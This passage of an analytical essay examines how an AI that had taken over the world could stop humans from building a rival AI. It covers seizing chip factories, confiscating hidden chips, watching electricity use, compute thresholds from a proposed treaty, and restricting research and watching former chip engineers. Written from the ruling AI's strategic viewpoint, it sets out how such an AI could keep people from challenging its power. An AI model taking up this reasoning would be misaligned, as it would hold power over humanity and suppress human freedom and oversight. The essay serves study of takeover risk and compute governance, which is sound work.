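| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Day 10 | No |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Year 2 | No |
| 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | Never | No |

For the large clusters, the authorities would rely on satellite pictures, compulsory declarations and manufacturers' sales records. For the small ones, they would pay owners to hand over their chips and run sting operations against illegal dealers. Broken chips would count as working ones until an inspector had certified their destruction, since someone might repair them. Scher and colleagues expect the 16-chip limit to be difficult to enforce, and they don't try to collect single chips. They can leave those alone because their treaty also bans dangerous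 research. Hardware denial at level 2 has no such ban, so the custodian would have to search for single chips too.

Disabling chips from a distance would be easier than searching for them. Scher and colleagues discuss kill switches and locks that stop a chip from working unless the authorities keep renewing its licence, so that a stolen chip would eventually shut down. Current chips have neither. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions secure against capable states, and perhaps one or two years to fit them to existing chips if the authorities already knew where the chips were. Hidden chips, which most need disabling, therefore couldn't be fitted with them. An owner could also refuse any software update that added tracking. The custodian could put locks in every chip it made in future, but it would have to rely on confiscation for existing ones.

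The remaining chips would gradually wear out. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, while Epoch AI says several years and notes that experts disagree. Those estimates reflect an industry that can always buy replacements. People who couldn't get more chips would run them gently, repair them and keep some switched off as spares to make their supply last longer.

Suppose people hid 100,000 chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year. About 12,000 would still work after 20 years, about 500 after 50 years, and fewer than 16 after about 83 years. If a third failed each year, the number would fall below 16 in about 22 years. Nobody knows the real failure rate for hidden chips that are treated carefully, but existing hardware becomes less of a threat to the custodian over time as long as nobody can make more.

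### What the electricity supply can reveal

Any chip the custodian failed to collect would still need power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the AI chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 count together needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. A custodian that controlled power stations could cut off most of that power by opening a few hundred switches.

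A 300-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about 240,000 American homes, according to the conversion in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. It needs a substation and large transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can measure. Scher and colleagues consider whether someone could hide the lines by burying them, but the digging would take a long time and be visible from above. A more promising way to hide a data centre would be to take over a site that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter. They propose inspecting all the smelters, which are few enough for this to be practical. The inspections would barely affect anyone who didn't work there.

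Sixteen H100s are much harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a standard server with eight H100s, so two servers draw 20.4 kilowatts, plus a little more for cooling. That is about as much as two home car chargers, and less than a ten-thousandth of the power of the 300-megawatt data centre.

Unlike car chargers, which run for a few hours at a time, the cluster might run continuously for weeks. At 22 kilowatts it would use about 530 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with about 30 for an average American home. Anyone who read the meter of an ordinary house would notice the difference. But a supermarket or a small factory uses more electricity than the cluster does, so its owner could hide the chips there without raising the bill much.

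Even a house is difficult to judge by its electricity meter, because heating it with chips would give the same reading as heating it with electric radiators. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, as a radiator does. One H100 with its share of a server gives off about as much heat as a portable heater, and all 16 could heat a large, draughty house in winter.

People could also avoid the electricity meter by generating their own power. Running 16 chips around the clock on solar power would take roughly 600 square metres of panels, a little over two tennis courts, and batteries for the night. A diesel generator would take up far less room.

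To stop such clusters by limiting power, the custodian would have to ration household electricity. A limit of five kilowatts per home would rule out fast car charging but still leave enough for three H100s. A limit low enough to stop one H100 would also stop people from boiling a kettle. The custodian would have to restrict solar panels and generators too, or people could generate the extra power themselves.

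A limit per site works much better on larger projects. A rule that nobody could draw more than one megawatt at a single site without an inspection would catch any project with more than about 700 H100s in one place, and would apply mainly to factories, large hospitals and similar buildings. Scher and colleagues find electricity monitoring useful only from 10,000 chips upwards. A custodian that ran the grid could detect smaller projects because it could read every meter instead of looking for unusual buildings from space.

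People could try to get around the megawatt rule by spreading a project over many buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this kind of distributed training as a likely problem for treaty inspectors. If 700 homes each ran one chip, each home's electricity use would look like that of a home with an extra heater. The chips would have to exchange a lot of data, but the custodian could use that traffic to find them only by monitoring people's communications.

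Controlling electricity can therefore enforce level 1 of hardware denial almost by itself, with little effect on households, but it does very little to stop people from running a few dozen modern chips. How much that matters depends on what people could do with so few chips, which depends on algorithmic progress.

### Krueger's plan to dismantle the supply chain

The fullest human proposal for hardware denial comes from David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who in 2026 called for governments to systematically dismantle the compute supply chain by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thinks this is an alternative to both unchecked AI development and state spying on everyone, and that people are wrong to believe they must choose between those two.

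Krueger would start with TSMC, then turn to Samsung and Intel, which he places perhaps a few years behind it, and to SMIC in China, which is further back. He would also shut down much of the work of the other leading companies in advanced AI hardware, including equipment makers such as ASML and Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. Governments could buy out the companies and offer people well over the market price for any chips they handed in. The United States and China would lead, and each country would need ways to check that the others were keeping their word.

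He also includes the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. These mainly supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon, although he describes them as the source of most of the high-quality silicon in chips. Closing them would disrupt chipmaking for a while, but as Akimitsu's point about common quartz suggests, it would not deprive anyone of silicon.

Scher and colleagues want many of the same controls but would keep the chip factories open. Under their treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and people would go on using existing AI. They consider a complete ban on making AI chips only as a fallback if monitoring fails. The treaty preserves more of what people value, but a country that left it could try to keep its factories. Because of this risk, Scher and colleagues would limit trade in chipmaking equipment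 more strictly than trade in chips.

Krueger leaves some doubt about how much he would close. A reader asked whether he meant to shut TSMC entirely, given that he seemed to expect phones and laptops to stay in production. The same advanced processes make chips for both phones and AI. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell the two apart, since current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that AI models use. A fab could then stay open to make phone chips, but someone would have to monitor it permanently because its equipment could go back to making AI chips.

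Krueger's strongest argument is that no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip, because the skill belongs to the company as a team. He says this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed in this industry, though it has succeeded in other technology industries. If he is right, breaking up the team would destroy knowledge that people couldn't easily recover from stolen documents. He accepts that governments might have to monitor former chip engineers to stop them from starting again, but not the general public.

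Krueger expects the plan to work less well the longer governments wait, because more countries will learn to make advanced chips, more chips will be in circulation, and better models will make each leftover chip more dangerous. An AI that took over in ten years might therefore find a much less concentrated industry than the one he describes.

### What changes when an AI is in control

Much of the difficulty in both plans comes from distrust between countries. Scher and colleagues have to plan for states that hide chips from inspectors, for Taiwan's unusual legal position and for members that withdraw after a year's notice. A custodian AI would have no treaty partners to satisfy. It could inspect any building in the world, and no state would be strong enough to run a secret project. It could also seize ASML and TSMC without compensating anyone. It might already have done so soon after taking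 over, to make more chips for itself.

The custodian could even supply people with phones from its own fabs, so that nobody had a legitimate reason to build a new fab. Chips are easy to count and withhold, and a large data centre gives off a lot of heat, which makes it easier to find. A custodian could take advantage of these facts as governments could, and more freely.

Denying people chips would be harder for a custodian in two ways. Krueger would leave nobody with advanced chips, whereas a custodian would keep enormous numbers of them, and people might steal some. Scher and colleagues aim only to delay superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people can build it safely. A custodian might need to prevent a rival for as long as people existed, or at least until its lead was so large that a rival would no longer threaten it.

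Concentration helps the custodian most on the day it takes over, when it can capture the whole industry by seizing a few dozen sites. After that, today's market shares no longer matter, only how difficult it would be for people to start making chips again from nothing.

Commercial fabs are so expensive partly because they have to make thousands of wafers a week to be profitable. A secret project might need only one wafer, which has room for several times the 16 chips in a small cluster. Many university laboratories own electron-beam machines, which can draw very fine patterns without EUV light. These machines are far too slow for a factory, but people with decades to spare could perhaps accept months of work on each chip. They would still have to line up dozens of layers with almost no defects, and the loss of TSMC's experience would hurt them most at this step.

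People with less efficient chips would need more electricity. If their chips used a thousand times as much energy per operation as the H100, a cluster that matched 16 H100s would draw about 22 megawatts, and the custodian could find it through the power supply. To stay under the one-megawatt limit, their chips would have to come within a factor of about 45 of the H100's efficiency. People have already done that without EUV. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip released in 2017, before EUV machines entered mass production, was roughly a seventh as efficient as the H100. Controlling electricity would therefore protect the custodian against people with crude chips, but not against people who had regained the technology of 2017.

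No source offers a reliable estimate of how long that would take, and several decades is as easy to defend as several centuries. The original developers of these methods had the world's industry behind them and could use each generation of computers to design the next. A small group in hiding would have neither advantage, and practical skills would fade as the last experienced engineers died. But textbooks would remain, and the group would know which methods had worked. Under hardware denial, its members would also be free to read about those methods, discuss them and teach them to their children.

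The custodian would also have to decide which small laboratories to inspect. In the first years it could probably ignore most of them and guard only the big chip factories, the equipment makers and their warehouses. If people later learned to make good chips with slower and smaller equipment, the custodian would have to check anyone with a clean room and precise tools, including makers of medical sensors, solar cells or lasers, most of whom would have no interest in AI.

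## How little computing power a rival AI would need

If a custodian AI seized the chip factories and the large data centres, people would still have many gaming computers and probably some AI chips it had failed to find. Whether it could ignore these machines depends on the least compute a rival AI would need. Published guesses imply minimums ranging from a training run about 2,000 times larger than the largest of late 2025 to a home computer from 1995.

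### Discovering, training and running

People who wanted to build a rival AI would need computing power to discover a method that works, train a system with it, and run that system. The amounts needed for each can differ enormously. A ruling AI that reliably blocked any one of the three would be safe from a rival built from scratch.

Discovery is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will matter. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that a general method of reasoning can't be too complicated for people to think up. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Evolution found such a method by trial and error and fit it into a brain that runs on about 10 watts. But a simple method may still take a lot of compute to find or to use.

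Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the discovery to come from researchers who publish experiments on toy models, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives some evidence against this, finding that certain improvements bring substantial gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50. Researchers with only home computers might test an idea like that, see little gain and drop it.

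Estimates of the compute needed to train a rival AI depend on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run the AI for a year. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) contrasts two values for this ratio. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so the ratio for humans is about 20. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolated from language models, that the ratio might be several hundred million.

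Suppose an AI needs 10^14 FLOP/s to run, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP a year. If training took about 20 times a year's running compute, which is the human ratio, it would need about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of what the largest training runs of late 2025 used. If training took 300 million times a year's running compute, it would need about 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as those runs.

Byrnes suspects that this ratio makes little practical difference to governments, because even if only a few companies could train an AGI, its weights would eventually leak and many people could then adapt it with little compute. The ratio matters a great deal to a custodian, though, because nobody else would be training large models and the only new weights that could leak would be the custodian's. If the ratio really is in the hundreds of millions, home computers are harmless as long as the custodian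 guards its weights.

### The case that a rival needs a huge training run

Every leading language model so far has needed a large training run, which is the simplest reason to think that such runs are necessary. Scher and colleagues write that frontier AI developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that this makes their treaty practical to verify. If a rival AI needed as many, level 1 of hardware denial might be enough, and level 2 would add a margin of safety.

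The treaty itself allows that much less computing power might be enough. *Article II*, an earlier version of the treaty's definitions, is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It mentions chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes and hardware faster than 15,840 trillion operations per second. Neither number sets a ban, though some readers have summarised the treaty's hardware limits as a restriction on chips or hardware of these kinds.

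"Advanced computer chips" are those made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer. Manufacturers reached 28 nanometres around 2011, so the category includes the chips in most phones and many cars. AI chips are a subset. Treaty members could trade the other advanced chips freely among themselves and would need permission only to sell them to outsiders.

The second number is the treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters, which is 16 H100s at 990 trillion operations per second each. The current draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion, which lowers the total to 15,824 trillion, and also requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. A footnote to *Article II* says the 16-chip limit is twice what the book describes as clearly safe, but probably still safe for some time.

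The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban outright any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The cluster limit supports these caps. At half their top speed in a low-precision mode, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so people with unmonitored chips could reach the lower cap easily but the upper one only very slowly.

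MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the caps are so low. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, took about four times as much computation. MIRI doesn't consider such models a threat to humanity, but it says nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. It calls its upper cap a gamble and compares AI developers to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead.

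Formulas called scaling laws predict how much better a model will get at guessing the next piece of text with more training compute, but nobody can reliably infer from this how capable it will be of doing research or seizing power. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late, whereas they can count the operations beforehand.

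Nuclear engineers can calculate whether a particular arrangement of uranium will start a chain reaction. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* describes a hypothetical equivalent for computers, a function that would take a machine's design, speed, memory and running time and return whether it could support a dangerous AI. Without such a function, the author is nearly certain only about the extremes. A single Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly safe, and any of the ten fastest supercomputers could almost certainly run a very powerful AGI.

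A custodian might be able to narrow that range by trying to build the smallest dangerous AI it could on isolated machines of different sizes. Each success would prove that a certain amount of hardware was enough. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the hardware was insufficient, since people might later find a method the custodian had missed.

### The case that a home computer might be enough

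Byrnes asks how much compute it would take to run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes the method has been widely known for about three years, so people have had time to make it efficient. He gives 75% odds that a January 2023 gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run such an AGI at human speed. He gives 85% odds that a gaming computer sold in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

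Byrnes starts from the brain, which shows that human-level thinking needs no more computation than a brain performs. Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses, called spikes, that pass through junctions called synapses. Byrnes takes his starting figures from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and by 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that passes through a synapse. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

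Byrnes argues for the lower part of that range. He thinks that 10^14 is a much better estimate of the number of synapses, that 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the average, and that one operation per spike is enough. He settles on 10^14 FLOP/s, about the same as a 4090's 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes considers even this a generous upper limit, because using the brain's methods should take far less compute than imitating its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He also gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact software copies of the console played its games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfect copy struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz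 PC, which had more than a hundred times the clock speed.

Memory is a weaker point in Byrnes's argument. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a 4090 graphics card. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit is about four times the card's memory, although the computer could keep some of the data elsewhere, and Byrnes thinks most memories are inactive at any moment. He kept his original odds. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, thinks training an AGI would take around 1,000 graphics processors, mainly because of memory.

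A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects to the comparison of speeds. A 4090 reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Brain activity is sparse (few synapses carry a spike at any instant), so a card imitating it might waste most of its operations. If so, Byrnes's estimate is too low unless programmers find a way to do the same thinking with full tables, as they have with language models.

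Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a much higher requirement. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was that an AI able to match people on a set of tests would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 300 H100s, five years after someone first demonstrated one. Byrnes considers this at least 3,000 times too high, but he admits that the forecasters had an easier target in mind, which developers might reach by making language models bigger. If he is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale.

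Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has made more extreme claims. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually achieved "AGI on a home computer from 1995", perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. He finds it plausible that a 286 would be too slow to process video in real time, and suspects that its maximum of 16 megabytes of memory is too little to hold the knowledge a person uses.

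Yudkowsky's claim is weak evidence without an argument to support it, but a custodian that expected to rule for more than a thousand years could not ignore it.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes extends his claim about running an AGI to training one. He thinks people could train from scratch the brain-like AI he expects on roughly one gaming card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He also thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could build a superintelligence once the method was known. In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still expects a different kind of AI, although his interviewer had been surprised by how capable Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, had become.

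The success of large language models counts against Byrnes's view that they can't reach superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence against his estimate of the minimum compute superintelligence requires, because the first method to work is rarely the most efficient. A custodian would have to worry about the most efficient method people might ever find. Even someone who thought Byrnes was ten times too confident in his estimate would still give it a 7.5% chance of being right, which is far too high for a custodian that wants to keep the risk of a rival to one in a million.

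However, a single AI as capable as von Neumann, running on a gaming computer, would not rival a superintelligence with most of the world's chips. Byrnes considers the objection that bigger AIs will always be smarter than smaller ones, and replies that a human-level AI could still make a pandemic. That is a good reply if the worry is people's safety, but an established custodian could survive a pandemic. The danger to the custodian is that people could copy such an AI onto thousands of gaming computers, creating a large research staff to work on chip design or better methods.

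### How fast the requirement is falling

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. They used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much faster fall for models from 2023 to 2025, with the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability dropping by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It fits a trend line to the models that reached each level with the least training compute. The estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. "Catch-up" progress is how quickly developers can match a capability that someone has already reached, which is usually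 easier than reaching it first.

That range may be too high. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests, or the test questions may have been in the training data. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, so they save compute in training but use more when they run. That helps a group that can train only briefly, but the group then needs more hardware to run the model.

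Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. It calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain", and says that different statistical assumptions could change some of them almost tenfold. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data and relatively little from new algorithms. People denied hardware could keep a good dataset, because it is only a file. But developers now use large models to produce a lot of training data, and people without such models could not easily make more.

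### A worked example

The largest training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A gaming card that sustained 95 trillion operations per second, slightly more than Byrnes's figure for the 4090, would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year. The gap between them is a factor of about 167,000. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, the time until one card could do the job in a year is:

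years = ln(167,000) / ln(r)

The table also gives the time for 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. They could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so their gap is a factor of about 1,000.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | One gaming card catches up after | 16 H100s catch up after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 years | 6 years |
| 6 times | 7 years | 4 years |
| 16 times | 4 years | 2.5 years |
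| 60 times | 3 years | 1.7 years |

Errors in the starting numbers make little difference. If the card were three times faster, it would catch up one year sooner at the slowest rate in the table and less than a year sooner at the others. The result depends mainly on the assumption that progress continues at the same rate, which it probably wouldn't under hardware denial.

Researchers made this progress while their compute was growing every year. They used that compute to test thousands of ideas, including some whose value appeared only in large models. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a speculative model of AI progress, assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. Hardware denial would end the progress that comes from more compute. It would also slow progress in software, because researchers would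 have to test their ideas on whatever machines they had left.

Nobody has measured how much progress would slow. If the compute needed fell to a third every decade instead of every year, one card would take about 110 years to catch up. If it fell to a third every century, one card would take about 1,100 years. Those happen to be close to the two periods Yudkowsky mentioned. Slower progress would give a custodian far more time, but would protect it permanently only if progress stopped before people's remaining machines were good enough for a rival AI.

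Training a capable AI will always take some computation, so better methods can lower the requirement only so far. The brain offers some evidence of how low it could go. If a brain runs at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's range, it performs between 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^25 operations in its first 20 years. One gaming card could match the low end in about two years, and 21,000 cards could match the high end in one year. The custodian can't treat even the high end as a safe minimum, because people might find a method that learns more efficiently than a brain. But evolution may have built useful knowledge into the brain before birth, in which case an AI that started from nothing would need more.

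In the example, the card could train a model as good as the best of late 2025. Those models did not take over the world, and a custodian would have to be more capable than they were. Suppose that training a rival would take 10^30 FLOP with the methods of 2025, or 2,000 times as much as the model in the example. One card would then need 18 years to catch up at the slowest rate of progress in the table, and seven years if the compute needed fell 16-fold each year. The higher target adds only three to seven years at these rates, but would add about 700 years if the compute needed fell to a third only once a century.

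If a rival had to be nearly as capable as the custodian, it would need more computing power whenever the custodian built more machines or found better methods of its own, and people might never catch up.

Byrnes's prediction doesn't fit the worked example, because he expects a new kind of AI to have its own relation between compute and performance. The trend in language models couldn't be used to predict it. One discovery could then close the whole gap in a few years, after decades without visible progress. A custodian that watched the trend for signs of the gap shrinking would have no warning.

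### Training with few or scattered chips

Recent research has made it easier to train large models without a data centre. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* includes a 2026 paper on training models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. Such a model is far too big for the processor's own memory, so the usual solution is to keep most of it in the computer's ordinary memory and move each part to the processor when it is needed.

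A computer with enough space to hold a model still has to perform every operation needed to train it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would commonly learn from at least two trillion tokens, which requires about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A single H100 chip running at half speed would take about 77 years to perform them, and a gaming card would take about 400 years.

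Adapting an existing model takes much less computing power. Training the same model on another 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 800 books, would take a gaming card about a week. Single-chip training is therefore most useful to people who already have the weights of a capable model. Developers have published many such models, and a custodian could not erase them by collecting chips, since people can store the files on ordinary disks. But models from before the takeover would start out far behind the custodian.

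Other research helps people train a model on machines in different places. Chips in a data centre normally exchange their results after every small step of training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one exchange could involve 200 gigabytes and take more than four hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. DiLoCo (2023) and OpenDiLoCo (2024), both on Gwern's list, need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine what their copies have learned.

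If this worked well at large scale, gaming cards could supply a great deal of computing power. Byrnes cites a report that people had bought 130,000 of the 4090s by early 2023, a few months after the card went on sale. Together, those cards could in principle perform 5 × 10^26 operations in about 15 months. In practice, slow connections and machines dropping out would greatly reduce their speed, and a secret group would have trouble recruiting 130,000 members. A few hundred trusted people are a more realistic threat. With one card each, 330 of them could reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year.

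The list also includes a tiny language model from 2026 that runs on a Commodore 64. It has 25,000 parameters, while a model with 100 billion has about four million times as many. This shows that almost any programmable machine can run the same kind of program as a modern AI, but it doesn't make the Commodore 64 dangerous.

### Whether a limit could let through only unethical AI

A contributor to LessWrong has argued that a badly chosen hardware limit would rule out ethical AGI but still allow unethical AGI. In this argument, an ethical AGI is one that reliably avoids harming others. It has to do extra work, such as finding out which atoms other beings are using before it takes any. If somebody deleted the part that does this work, the AGI could run on a computer smaller than the smallest one that could run an ethical AGI. If people obeyed a limit between those two sizes, any AGI they built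 would be unethical.

The reasoning is plausible, but the range may be very narrow. To plan anything ambitious, an AGI already has to understand what people own, want and are likely to do, so taking this knowledge into account might add only a little to the program. An ethical AGI could also run more slowly on the same machine, if it had enough memory. The limit would then have to fall within that narrow range to have the effect the argument describes.

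The argument also leaves out how much the limit reduces the chance of an AGI being built at all. The chance of an unethical AGI is:

P(unethical AGI) = P(AGI built) × P(unethical, if built)

Suppose that without a limit there is a 50% chance that people build an AGI and a 90% chance that any AGI they build is unethical. The risk of an unethical AGI is then 45%. If a badly placed limit cuts the chance of building one to 5% but makes it certain to be unethical, the risk falls to 5%. The limit makes things worse only if it barely reduces the chance of an AGI, or if people were likely to build an ethical one that could have protected them. Commenters who think that almost every AGI would be unethical anyway consider any limit high enough to permit one too high.

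The argument matters more to people than to a custodian. The custodian would want a compute limit low enough to prevent both ethical and unethical AGIs, because an ethical AGI that tried to free humanity would be just as much of a rival. People would have reason to worry that an AI they built secretly on a few old machines would be less trustworthy than one they could have built with plenty of compute, and that might persuade some of them not to try.

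### Which level of denial would be enough

The next table lists the main estimates of training compute, how long 16 H100s would take to complete each training run, and how many gaming cards could complete it in a year.

| What a rival would need | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Gaming cards to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like speed, language-model ratio | 10^30 | 2 million years | 330 million |
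| As much as the largest runs of late 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 years | 167,000 |
| 20 years of a brain, Carlsmith's highest value | 6 × 10^25 | 125 years | 21,000 |
| The treaty's cap on training | 10^24 | 2 years | 330 |
| 20 years of a brain, Byrnes's value | 6 × 10^22 | 46 days | 21 |
| One gaming card for a year | 3 × 10^21 | 2 days | 1 |

Under level 1 with the one-megawatt rule, people could run about 700 H100s at one site, which would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Level 2 would take away the H100s but not the gaming cards. About 1,500 gaming computers could run on a megawatt, including their cooling, and would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. Moving from level 1 to level 2 therefore reduces the computation possible at a single site only about fivefold. Level 2 helps more by shrinking the total stock of chips that people could link across many sites.

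Level 2 would work as long as a rival needed much more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, as it would in the first three rows of the table. If Byrnes is right about the brain, 21 gaming cards in a garage would be enough, and the custodian would need level 3. If Yudkowsky is right about the home computer from 1995, the chips inside many televisions and internet routers are already fast enough, so even level 3 might eventually fail and the custodian would then need level 4.

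The custodian could begin with level 2 and move to level 3 only when it had to. To know when, it would have to follow people's research, and a small group might not publish a discovery that lowered the computing requirement. The custodian could also try to keep that requirement high by forbidding research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose for human governments. People might then keep their computers, but they would lose some of the freedom of thought and speech that hardware denial was supposed to protect.

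## Whether control of hardware spreads to speech and people

Each time a better method makes it possible to build a rival AI on weaker machines, the custodian AI has to either take away more machines or stop people from finding and sharing such methods. The second option means controlling research, publication and teaching.

### Lower limits or fewer ideas

Scher and colleagues chose to restrict research, although they call this controversial and "normally a bad idea". On the standard estimate of algorithmic progress, the largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore shrinks to a third of its size each year. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s would therefore have to drop to one H100 after about two and a half years, and to one gaming card in under five. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

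The treaty would therefore restrict training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training across scattered machines, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. More efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find. If the treaty's officials prohibited any of this work, members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

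Scher and colleagues hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within it. That boundary could be hard to maintain, because the treaty allows for later restrictions on brain-inspired AI and on connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, if those fields seem likely to lead to superintelligence. If Byrnes is right that the brain's method would run on a gaming computer, neuroscience is the research that most threatens a custodian, and many neuroscientists are trying to treat epilepsy or dementia.

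The United States already has one law of this kind, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. A similar law on AI methods would affect far more speech, because millions of people study or use machine learning, while very few want to publish bomb designs.

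A custodian might manage without such a law for a long time, because taking away hardware also slows research. In an online discussion of *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, one contributor preferred to limit the supply of computing power and let research on methods continue, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If that share stopped and the remaining tenth continued at its old pace, the compute needed would fall to a third every decade instead of every year. The safe limit would then take about 47 years, rather than five, to fall from 16 H100s to one gaming card. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* also considers limiting AI mainly through compute instead of algorithms, which it describes as more enforceable. A few decades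 would be a success for a human treaty, but a custodian that meant to rule for longer would face the same choice later.

Another commenter thought limits on data centres would not be enough, because researchers who could talk freely would probably find and publish a method that ran on modest hardware, as Byrnes expects. This commenter wanted penalties for spreading new knowledge about learning algorithms and, ideally, a ban on training new researchers. The precedent was military radar, on which the US government has restricted publication since the Second World War. An author of the scenario answered that such rules would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The author was still open to the idea if it gained enough political support. A custodian would not need an informed public, so the first objection would not deter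 it.

### Watching the people who know how

Krueger's plan for dismantling the chip industry does not ban ideas. At most, governments would watch former chip workers, which he says is nowhere near mass surveillance. His claim is plausible because the group is small. The main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, or roughly one in 8,000 people worldwide, and only a few thousand of them may be crucial. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the AI research they would restrict.

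Watching these people does not require listening to their conversations. The treaty relies on interviews with former researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside organisations that do work close to what is forbidden, and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could also pay specialists to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, provided peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would be less likely to sell their skills. A custodian could give every former chip engineer a generous pension using a trivial share of its resources.

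Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers. They think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. A ruling AI could not use this argument to justify tracking researchers, because it would already hold the concentrated power that their proposed treaty is meant to prevent.

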